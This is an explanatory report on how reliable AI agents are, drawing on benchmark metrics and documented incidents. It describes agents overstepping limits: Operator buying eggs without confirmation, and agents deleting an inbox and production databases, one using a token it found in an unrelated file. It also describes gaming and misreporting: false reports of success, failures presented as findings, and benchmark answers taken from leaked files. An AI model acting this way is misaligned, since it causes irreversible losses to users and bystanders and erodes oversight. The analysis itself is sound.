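**Robustness** is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. A score of 0.91 for wording means GPT-5.5 kept 91% of its accuracy on GAIA when the requests were written in messier language.

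**Safety** combines how often agents broke rules with how badly. Compliance is the share of attempts with no violation. For harm severity, the researchers take the worst violation in each offending attempt, weight it 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and subtract the average from one. The combined score is

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity).

For GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, this gives 1 − 0.064 × 0.60 = 0.96. The score is high even though the agent broke at least one rule in about 6% of attempts and the average violation was slightly worse than medium.

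The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare disasters. The overall score is an index, so a score of 0.84 does not mean that an agent will work 84% of the time.

### What improved and what did not

Reliability still lags accuracy in the Princeton group's current scores. Its *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* puts the 15 agents between 16.7% and 80.0% in accuracy and between 0.69 and 0.87 in overall reliability, averaged over the two tests. To compare older and newer models from the same developer in more detail, this section uses the Google figures from Princeton's *Provider* page for that company and the older OpenAI figures on τ-bench from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

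| Models and test | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 60.3% → 79.5% | 0.81 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.73 → 0.89 | 0.57 → 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5, GAIA | 33.2% → 62.8% | 0.72 → 0.79 | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.81 → 0.88 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 71.8% → 82.1% | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.66 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.67 → 0.57 |
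| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% → 76.2% | 0.78 → 0.82 | 0.73 → 0.83 | 0.71 → 0.79 | 0.75 → 0.72 |

Calibration improved in all four comparisons, meaning that newer agents' confidence ratings are closer to their overall success rates. Discrimination, which measures how well those ratings separate successful attempts from failed ones, fell in three of the four. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate agent on the tracker, scores only 0.52 for discrimination on τ-bench, so its confidence ratings would be almost useless to a user deciding which of ten bookings to check.

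Outcome consistency barely changed between the two OpenAI models, even though GPT-5.5 nearly doubled its predecessor's accuracy on GAIA. The Google models improved more, by 0.10 and 0.13. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that consistency has improved little overall, which fits their full set of models, but at least one developer seems to have made real progress. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

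Across models, agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order in which they performed them. In a coding task, a different order may be a nuisance for whoever reviews the work. In a purchase, it can decide the outcome, because an agent might read the refund terms only after paying.

Most models handled injected faults and changed formats well. Paraphrased requests were harder, particularly on GAIA, where the older Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its accuracy. A misunderstood request can lead to only a limited set of actions on τ-bench, while on the open web it can send the agent on a different search.

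Rule compliance has improved markedly since the weakest early models. Claude 3 Haiku completed only 36% of its τ-bench attempts without a violation, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5. Recent gains are less clear, since GPT-5.2 had already reached 95%. The most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to delegate purchases. The $640 ticket is a different error, because the airline charged the correct price for the wrong fare.

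### How GPT-5.5 compares with A and B

GPT-5.5's accuracy on τ-bench is 79.5%, nearly the same as that of the two imaginary agents. Its results can be roughly reconstructed from the published figures. The paper describes five runs of each of the 26 tasks, or 130 attempts, but no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 79.5%. Three runs of each task would make 78 attempts, and 62 successes out of 78 does give 79.5%. The scores for outcome consistency and compliance also fit 78 attempts.

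If that is right, GPT-5.5 must have solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks every time, failed two or three every time, and given mixed results on five. Its pass^3 is then about 70% and its pass@3 about 90%. A would score 80% on both, while B would score 51% and 99%. GPT-5.5 is therefore closer to A than to B on this test, and a business that ran the same 26 requests repeatedly could learn a lot about which ones not to give it. The GAIA results are less favourable, with an outcome consistency of only 0.60.

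The reconstruction also shows how small the sample is. GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six τ-bench tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, so their outcome consistency differs by a single task, which is too small a gap for ranking agents.

### How far the findings reach

The two benchmarks cover only part of what consumers might ask an agent to do. GAIA tests question answering and involves no purchases. In τ-bench, the agent works for the airline rather than the customer and has the airline's tools and policies. A personal agent booking a flight has to deal with an unfamiliar website, saved cards and the user's unstated preferences. The study therefore provides better evidence that agents with similar accuracy can differ in reliability than it does about how often a personal agent will buy the wrong ticket.

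The study also used only one scaffold, the program that runs the model's working loop, for each benchmark. A commercial agent may have a better one, with checks before payment or automatic retries, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that another scaffold could give quite different results. Setting the temperature to zero, however, may have made some models look more consistent than they would in ordinary use.

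The safety scores depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, which is older than most of the agents it assessed. It may miss a subtle breach or wrongly flag a legitimate action. The researchers list the use of a model as judge among the study's weaknesses and want to add human checks.

Mistakes in the benchmark can matter as much as the choice of model. On the original 50 τ-bench tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% for accuracy and 0.56 for overall predictability; on the 26 verified ones it scored 71.8% and 0.78. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task correctly looks both inaccurate and overconfident. The right verdict can also depend on whose interests count, because a customer might welcome help that evades a business's policy, while the business might not. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.5* that, according to Anthropic, one benchmark failed that model because it helped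 a customer in an unanticipated way. Under the marking scheme, the agent should have refused requests to change something, but the model found a way around the rule.

The Princeton group has also had to correct its own work, which at first overstated how erratic agents were. Its earlier formula for outcome consistency overestimated the variance of pass-or-fail results, by a quarter when there were five runs. Any task with mixed results therefore received a negative score, which the program raised to zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times. In an early account of the study, Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome-consistency scores of 30% to 75%. The corrected averages on the tracker range from 55% to 87%, although newer models account for some of the rise.

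The group also found that agents could get GAIA answers without solving the tasks. Some answers were in a file the agent could access, the names of other files revealed which benchmark was being run, and some agents went straight to websites that hosted the answers. Princeton has sanitised the files and blocked common sites that host the answers. The leaks would have inflated accuracy, but the audit also found faults that lowered it, including a missing software component that made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

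Claude 3 Haiku failed about five tasks in six and still has an overall reliability of 0.69, so reliability scores have had much less room to improve than accuracy scores. Between Claude 3 Haiku and the agent at the top of the tracker, the gap to a perfect reliability score shrank by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13, while the failure rate fell by about 70%, from 83% to 25%. Reliability still trails accuracy on this calculation, but by less than a graph of the two scores suggests.

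The newest model on the tracker in late November 2026 dated from May, and the tracker doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's dots run on. Pan and colleagues argued in September that evidence of reliability may no longer be valid when the model, its instructions or its tools change, and that developers should then repeat the affected tests. They agree with the Princeton group that average accuracy does not establish reliability, and they recommend that tests report whether all of k attempts succeed. Their paper adds no new measurements of consumer agents, so it cannot show whether the gap between accuracy and reliability has narrowed since May.

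### Whether enough accuracy would settle the matter

One objection to measuring reliability separately from accuracy is that it is redundant. An agent that never fails is also consistent, and it can correctly report complete confidence every time. On this view, developers should keep raising accuracy, and reliability will follow.

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true at 100% accuracy but say that current models are far from that level on realistic tasks. They expect researchers to keep designing harder tests as models improve. Below 100%, two agents with the same score can still differ as A and B do. A developer can investigate a fixed group of failures and warn users about them, which is much harder if the failures change from run to run.

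The reply is convincing at 80% accuracy but somewhat less so as accuracy rises, because an agent's outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is its average accuracy. The minimum is 0.36 at 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so very accurate agents have to be consistent. But high accuracy doesn't by itself make the remaining failures mild or easy to spot. If an agent gets one booking in a hundred wrong and can't identify which one, the user must either check all hundred or accept the occasional loss.

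The accuracy an agent needs depends on the stakes. Rabanser and colleagues suggest 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that act alone in high-stakes settings, and doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%, so they reject a straight-line forecast from the recent trend, which would bring perfect reliability in about three years. They acknowledge that they could be wrong about future progress.

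Many users might accept lower reliability when buying a plane ticket than they would in running a nuclear plant. If every failure costs $640, the average loss per booking is $128 at 80% accuracy and $6.40 at 99%. A company that handles a million bookings could treat $6.40 as a running cost, but a user who makes one booking loses either nothing or the full $640.

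## How well agents do shopping, booking, email and office tasks

How often agents succeed depends heavily on the task. The best agents complete about nine in ten of the short computer tasks in one widely used test, fewer than half of the long tasks in its successor, and about one in six paid freelance projects. There is less current evidence on shopping and booking, where mistakes most directly cost the user money.

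### Operating a computer

OSWorld-Verified consists of 369 tasks on a real desktop computer, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, and a program checks the results. People typically need about two minutes per task, and gentic.news, a site that lists benchmark scores, puts human accuracy at 72.4%. That figure is only a rough comparison because it comes from the original OSWorld, before its maintainers fixed more than 300 faults in 2025. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the leading system had reached 90.2% by August 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% in a single run. Scores this high leave little room for the test to measure further progress.

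*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a much harder successor to OSWorld, which the same research group released in June 2026. It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file a travel expense claim by reading the company's policy, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and taking the employee's details from an old report. A new email that changes the claim may arrive while the agent is working.

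The tasks have about 27 checkpoints each. Programs check most of them, and language models judge the rest, which account for 11.5% of the score. Two people worked through every task to confirm it was feasible and time it, so the human baseline is a duration, not a success rate.

An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. The partial score also gives credit for unfinished work.

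| Model | Completed in full | Partial score | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's creators, June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard, December 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% | Google, offline tasks only, best of three runs |

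The highest completion rate, 44.3% for Opus 5, comes from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped develop the test. The leaderboard also lists a result of 31.4% for Opus 5 at the same effort setting. Different versions of the benchmark might explain the gap. Steel.dev, which collects reported scores, warns that the June and August releases differ in tasks and grading, and that the rows of such a table are not directly comparable. Neither site lists a result for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

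On the tasks it didn't finish, Opus 5 earned about 60% of the credit on average, but partial credit may be of little use to someone whose expense claim has the right receipts and the wrong account code. Its errors are also heavily concentrated, with several in some tasks and none in others. If it passed each of 27 checkpoints independently 77.7% of the time, it would complete about one task in a thousand, far fewer than it actually does.

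### Shopping and booking

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of the model behind dots, gives a speed figure as its main evidence about everyday web tasks. With updated software, the model completes tasks from Mind2Web, a collection based on real websites, 1.9 times as fast as its predecessor. OpenAI gives no success rate for those tasks and no result for Online-Mind2Web, a related test on live websites. A live test is more realistic, but scores from different months are hard to compare because shops redesign their pages and block some visitors.

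The Princeton group's airline test doesn't fill this gap, because its agent worked for the airline and not for the traveller.

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent must start booking the Deluxe Suite at Le Meurice, a Paris hotel, and stop before entering personal information. A promotional pop-up keeps moving across the page. The agent finds the close button in its screenshot and requests a click, but the button has moved by the time the program performs the click. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes this failure to timing, since the agent interpreted the screenshot correctly. A person would close the pop-up easily. Faster agents should have less trouble with it, so OpenAI's speed figure is relevant here.

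The hotel site runs on the researchers' own servers and never blocks agents, whereas United Airlines now says it will block them. The task also ends before payment. To find out how often a personal agent makes the $640 mistake, a tester would have to put the refund conditions behind a link, let the agent pay, and check whether it had bought a fare the user would accept.

### Email, calendars and a simulated working day

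The most favourable result for office errands comes from Composio, which sells software for connecting agents to apps. *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks* (Gjorgjievski, 2026) describes 47 tasks on 17 live business accounts, including Gmail, Google Calendar and Slack. Fable 5 completed all 47, and GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, completed 45.

This is encouraging because the accounts were real, and direct connections spare the agent from dealing with moving pop-ups and awkward menus. But Composio chose the tasks and benefits if agents look dependable. Even a perfect result on 47 tasks is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, enough to cause many wrong emails over a year.

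Researchers have also begun to simulate whole organisations. *AutoBuddy* (2026) describes a generator that creates a company with employees, projects and access rights, then gives the agent one employee's mail, chat, calendar and files. The generator works out the correct outcome from the company's records and rules, including which facts a message must contain, where it should go and who may see it. An agent that sends an accurate summary to the wrong people therefore fails, a mistake that would be missed by a program that only checked whether a message was sent.

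ORGWorld, another simulation, covers nine-hour working days in which agents must keep up with changing responsibilities and follow the organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models tested stayed below 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The two leading scores would fit 39 and 31 successes in 56 days, so the gap between them could be partly luck, but their lead over most other models is too large for that. Users who judge AI agents by the best one may be disappointed by the agent in a cheaper product.

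The colleagues in these tests are simulated too. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which compares such tests, reports that ORGWorld's colleagues follow prewritten scripts. Scripts and automatic checks keep simulated colleagues in their roles but do not measure how closely those colleagues resemble real ones, who may forget to reply or change their minds.

### Paid freelance and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that clients have paid for. The Decoder reported that it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. They include product designs, floor plans, advertising videos and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Human evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of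 projects that pass.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 now scores 15.8%, nearly twice Opus 4.8's 8.3%. Early reports put Fable 5's score at 16.1% because the evaluators had judged only 218 of the projects by then.

A second professional presumably wouldn't match the first every time, so a realistic human baseline is below 100%. Still, most of the agents' work is clearly below a professional standard. The Center for AI Safety shows a ring design, an advertisement and a floor plan by Fable 5 as examples of progress, but says none of them would be accepted as finished work.

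Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested agents on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. The output for every task would still have needed to be revised or rejected.

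In November, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. The standard is high, and many small firms would accept a chart that Epoch's designers would redo.

Results on other office tests vary widely. On Agents' Last Exam V1.1, a set of long professional tasks with checkable outcomes, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Fable 5.2 at 46.9%. The best agent Snorkel AI lists for building a financial model in a spreadsheet scores 15.8%. On AutomationBench, which simulates customer support, sales and finance systems, OpenAI reports 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. A small business can't use these scores to predict how an agent would handle its invoices.

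### What a 50% or 80% time horizon means

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises agents' abilities as time horizons. It measures how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, and how often an agent completes each one. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer. A common way to write such a curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

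where t is the time a person needs, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls. The 50% horizon is h. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

The choice of threshold makes a large difference. Suppose an imaginary agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of 96 minutes. The same curve then gives the following:

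| Success rate the user wants | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 96 minutes |
| 95% | 16 minutes |
| 99% | About 2 minutes |

The last two rows are rough, because they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and a few faulty tasks could change them. They still show why an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work may be unsuitable for paying bills unattended.

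A 50% success rate can be good enough when the work is quick to check. If a report takes a person eight hours to write and ten minutes to check, someone who delegates it to the imaginary agent spends ten minutes checking it and, half the time, another eight hours redoing it. That averages 4 hours 10 minutes, a large saving. Delegating the purchase of a plane ticket may save little time, because checking the fare conditions can take nearly as long as buying the ticket, and even at its 80% horizon the agent fails one time in five.

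Time horizons also fit everyday work less well than they fit software work. In the June tests for OSWorld 2.0, completion rates for two leading models did fall with task length, from 20–24% on tasks under 45 minutes to zero on the longest. But of the tasks that take people under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer for humans. Agents could finish some coding that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music, which some professionals do quickly. People deciding what to delegate to an agent therefore can't rely on how long the job would take a person.

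### What still goes wrong

*OSWorld 2.0* examines records of failed attempts and finds that agents often lose track of what the task requires. They now rarely fail because they can't click or type. In one purchase-order task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is working, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 left the row intact but missed one colleague's approval. Both models are from early 2026, and newer ones may handle this better.

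Agents also guess when they should ask. In one task, a student visa application lacked some financial evidence, and weaker agents submitted it without asking the user for the missing papers. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome and waits for a reply before consequential decisions. It gives examples but no success rate. Only 6 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 test whether an agent asks the user, so an agent could score well overall and still fail to ask when it should. In household use, the most common difficulty may well be that the agent doesn't know what the user wants, since few people spell out that they want two beds or a refundable fare.

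Agents also still make plain reasoning errors. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues reported that it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An agent analysing a small business's sales could similarly mistake missing records for a fall in demand.

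False reports of success are harder to catch. For a bathroom redesign in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no textures. The client would have had to open the 3D file to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed 6.25%. Agents' own checks may be no better. The Center found that agents tended to be too optimistic about their work, and agents in OSWorld 2.0 spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors.

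Published scores seldom show whether an agent failed because it reasons poorly or because it is inconsistent. An agent that buys the wrong fare in a test may never open the refund conditions, or may open them four times out of five, and a single attempt can't distinguish the two. Much of the evidence comes from single attempts, including the behaviour analysis in *OSWorld 2.0*, which therefore calls its findings about models' working styles descriptive rather than causal. Google's best-of-three figure is even less informative about consistency because it leaves out the two weaker runs.

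Repeating each task, as the Princeton group did, would show which failures persist. Testers would also have to read the record of each attempt, because a persistent failure could come from a blocked website rather than bad reasoning. Pan and colleagues argue that a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning is still a reasoning failure, though completion scores usually count it as a success. They also argue that an agent behaves reliably when it stops for human review because its evidence is incomplete, which completion scores usually count as a failure.

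### How tests differ from homes and offices

Tests leave out some of the problems agents face in ordinary life. OSWorld 2.0 uses hosted copies of websites, partly to avoid changing layouts and blocks on automated visitors, which an agent shopping on real sites has to handle. It also keeps names, dates and amounts consistent across a user's records, except where a conflict is part of the task. A family's inbox is likely to be messier, with old addresses and two versions of the same booking.

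Testers also tend to give agents more computing power than a cheap subscription is likely to provide. Claude Opus 4.8 used about $72 of computation per task to reach its 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, and the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per freelance project. Using less computation can lower scores. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 at 18.8% and 22.3% on its lowest effort setting, and 31.4% and 44.3% on its highest. A product that uses a low setting to save money could be much less accurate than the advertised model.

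Tests can also understate how well a product works. The scaffold may be outdated or clumsy. When the researchers let Opus 4.7 send several actions at once, its completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 13.9% to 18.2% with no change to the model. A personal agent that has worked for someone for months may already know their usual airport and preferred seat, which a fresh test account can't reproduce. Test designers also choose difficult tasks on purpose, because easy ones no longer distinguish between models, whereas most household errands take less than an hour and a half. Under strict scoring, a task fails if any checkpoint is missed, even though a user could fix some of these misses in a few seconds.

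The effect of these differences depends on the task. An agent that adds events to a calendar through a direct connection may do better at home than agents do in long desktop tests, while one that has to get through an unfamiliar shop's checkout may do worse.

### The case that the gap is closing

Agents' scores have risen very fast. The completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 roughly doubled in under six months, even allowing for some changes to the test. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than a year. On AutomationBench, GPT-6 Astra scored more than twice as high as OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 18.1%.

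Agents may also be hallucinating less and behaving more safely. In an internal OpenAI test, Astra hallucinated at a rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2% for Sol. On computer tasks chosen to provoke unsafe behaviour, the rate of such behaviour fell from 22.0% to 2.4%. OpenAI designed these tests and sells the model, but drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

Test scores can also understate progress. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers keep removing tasks that agents can do, the average score will stay low even as agents become useful for more tasks.

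Experienced users report a similar change. Pawel Jozefiak (2026), who runs a personal agent on Anthropic's models, called GPT-6 Astra "a generation ahead at using my computer" in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, wrote that the model still falls well behind people in some areas, but no longer because of simple errors or hallucinations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, expected no noticeable improvement from Fable 5.2 over the cheaper Opus 5.5 for "a thousand household uses". Agents may already be good enough for most of these uses, or a stronger model may not help much with the remaining problems, such as a shop that blocks agents or a preference the user never mentioned.

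This case is strong for short tasks that users can check easily, but weaker for long ones. The leading agents still fail on about three in ten of ORGWorld's simulated days and more than half of OSWorld 2.0's tasks, and many products don't use the leading models. Part of the recent rise in Remote Labor Index scores came from larger budgets and better scaffolds, including a second agent that criticises the first one's work. Users benefit from these improvements only if their product includes them.

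Retrying helps somewhat when a failed attempt does little harm. Three independent attempts would raise a 44% chance of success to about 82%, but the clustered failures in OSWorld 2.0 suggest that the same agent fails some tasks repeatedly, so the gain would probably be smaller. The user must also be able to recognise the successful attempt, and retries do not help with a purchase like the $640 flight.

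## How a small error becomes a costly loss

Most of an agent's errors cost little. In early 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked Operator to look for a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one for $13 a month. Fowler was paying $68, so he doubted the price and checked the browser window. The website offered a plan for $13 less than his current one, and Operator had missed the minus sign. In the same week of testing, Operator spent $31 of his money on a dozen eggs without permission, Fowler wrote in an article that the NZ Herald republished.

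Nothing happened after the first error because Fowler looked before anyone changed the plan. An error usually becomes a costly loss through a chain with five links, which the $640 flight illustrates:

1. **A wrong inference.** The agent misreads a page, an instruction or the state of its task. Here it takes a non-refundable fare for a refundable one.
2. **Access broader than the task needs.** An agent that can only search for flights can recommend the wrong one but can't buy it.
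3. **An irreversible action.** The airline keeps the $640 under its fare conditions.
4. **No effective check.** Nobody examines the purchase before it goes through, or the payment screen leaves out the refund conditions.
5. **Late discovery.** The user learns about the fare weeks later, when the airline's free cancellation period is over.

The links affect one another. If the airline allows free cancellation for a day, the purchase becomes irreversible only because the user doesn't notice the mistake within that day.

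Suppose an agent makes a wrong inference in 5% of tasks. Its access lets one in five of those errors do harm, checks miss half of the harmful actions, and half of those missed become irreversible before anyone notices. The user then suffers a lasting loss in 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25% of tasks, or one in 400. If the user connects more accounts, so that every error can do harm, the figure rises to one in 80, even though the agent is just as accurate.

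Breaking any link would prevent or reduce the loss, so calling one decisive takes some judgement. In the cases below, the decisive link is the one somebody could most easily have broken while still getting the task done.

### The $31 eggs

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, dates the egg purchase to 7 February 2025. Fowler had told Operator to look for the lowest price on a dozen eggs, delivered to his address. Operator needed to be logged in to grocery delivery services to compare prices, and Fowler did not consider at the time that the logins also let it use his saved credit cards.

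Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart instead, and he walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip, delivery and other fees brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported a total of $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

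It is unclear why Operator placed the order. Permission to add eggs to a basket may have made the difference between pricing an order and placing one less clear. In any case, OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and it didn't ask.

Fowler could hardly have withheld the login, since Operator needed it to see the prices. But a confirmation request, which Operator didn't send, would have stopped the order with almost no effort on his part. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that it was examining why Operator "occasionally" didn't send confirmations, which suggests that this was not the only time. The company promised stricter confirmation requirements and later said, as AARP reported, that ChatGPT's agent mode would ask permission before purchases.

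The card alert limited the damage because Fowler learned of the purchase within minutes, though he still feared Operator might buy more. The charge went to his card, and he doesn't say whether he got a refund.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the Meta safety researcher, described how an OpenClaw agent had deleted her inbox. According to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* (2026), Yue had asked the agent to suggest which messages to delete or archive. It was supposed to ask before acting, but it started deleting messages at high speed, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

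Yue told her followers on X that the same arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but that in her real inbox the agent lost her original instruction, Goldman reported. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so programs that run agents often shorten or drop the older parts of a long session. An instruction given at the start may therefore be lost in a large inbox even if it was kept in a small one. If that happened here, longer testing in the small inbox would not have revealed the problem.

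The error did damage because the agent had broad access. It needed only read permission to suggest deletions, and with that it could have lost the same instruction and produced nothing worse than a poor list. Yue would then have had to delete the messages herself or grant further permission, a small inconvenience for protecting an inbox. She noticed the deletions as they happened, but the agent was fast enough to do damage anyway. Yue bore the loss and called it a "rookie mistake". Goldman's article does not say whether she recovered the messages.

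Another OpenClaw agent bothered people besides its user. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had been using OpenClaw to send himself a daily news digest. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reported that after Boyd gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts. The digest did not require that access, and Boyd could not undo the messages once people had read them.

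### Replit and PocketOS

The same problem is more expensive when it affects a business database. Danilchenko writes in *AI Agent Guardrails That Work* that in 2025 an agent from Replit, which sells tools for building software, destroyed a software founder's database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change a program. The agent evidently could still change the live data, so the freeze depended on the agent following an instruction. Here too, access seems to have been decisive. Removing the agent's permission to write to the live database would have enforced the freeze whether or not the agent followed the instruction.

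The PocketOS case is much better documented. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding product, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, and ran into a problem with a login credential.
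2. It inferred that deleting a storage volume would fix the problem. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses at its hosting company, Railway.
4. The token also allowed deletions. With a single request, the agent deleted the volume that held the live database, along with the backups stored there. This took nine seconds.

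The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at the rental firms to collect their cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The newest customers were missing from the restored database but were still being billed.

Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same request directly did not. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay for programs. It also keeps disaster backups at another site, although these had looked unavailable to PocketOS after the deletion.

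Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it had full control. Abdelwahab replied that customers could restrict a token to one project and environment, but that this one covered the whole account, and conceded that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Both versions imply that PocketOS had stored a far more powerful token than it needed.

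In the essay *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) treats access as the main lesson, because PocketOS's written rules forbade destructive actions but the agent's access allowed them. A restricted token would have prevented the deletion, but the missing undo was probably decisive. Railway already offered one on its website, and Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. With a 48-hour delay before deletion, the same mistake with the same token would probably have caused a short interruption instead of a weekend of emergency work. PocketOS could also have limited the damage by keeping a recent backup with another company.

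Crane gave a lot of weight to what he called the agent's confession. When he asked it for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and stated that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what caused the action. The deletion request, which both sides agree on, and the token's permissions are better evidence.

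PocketOS and its customers lost working time, and Railway did the recovery work. Crane gave no figure for the loss but had contacted a lawyer. By the time the data was back, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). The rental firms deserve the most sympathy because they had no say in how PocketOS used agents or stored its keys.

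### The gym waitlist

The people who suffered the main loss in the cases of the eggs and the inbox had at least chosen to use an agent, but in Australia in 2026, an agent allegedly harmed a stranger. A man named Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, had asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude to book a popular gym class. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 30 April, and the Australian broadcaster ABC reported it on 10 August. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* retells the ABC's story and quotes the messages.

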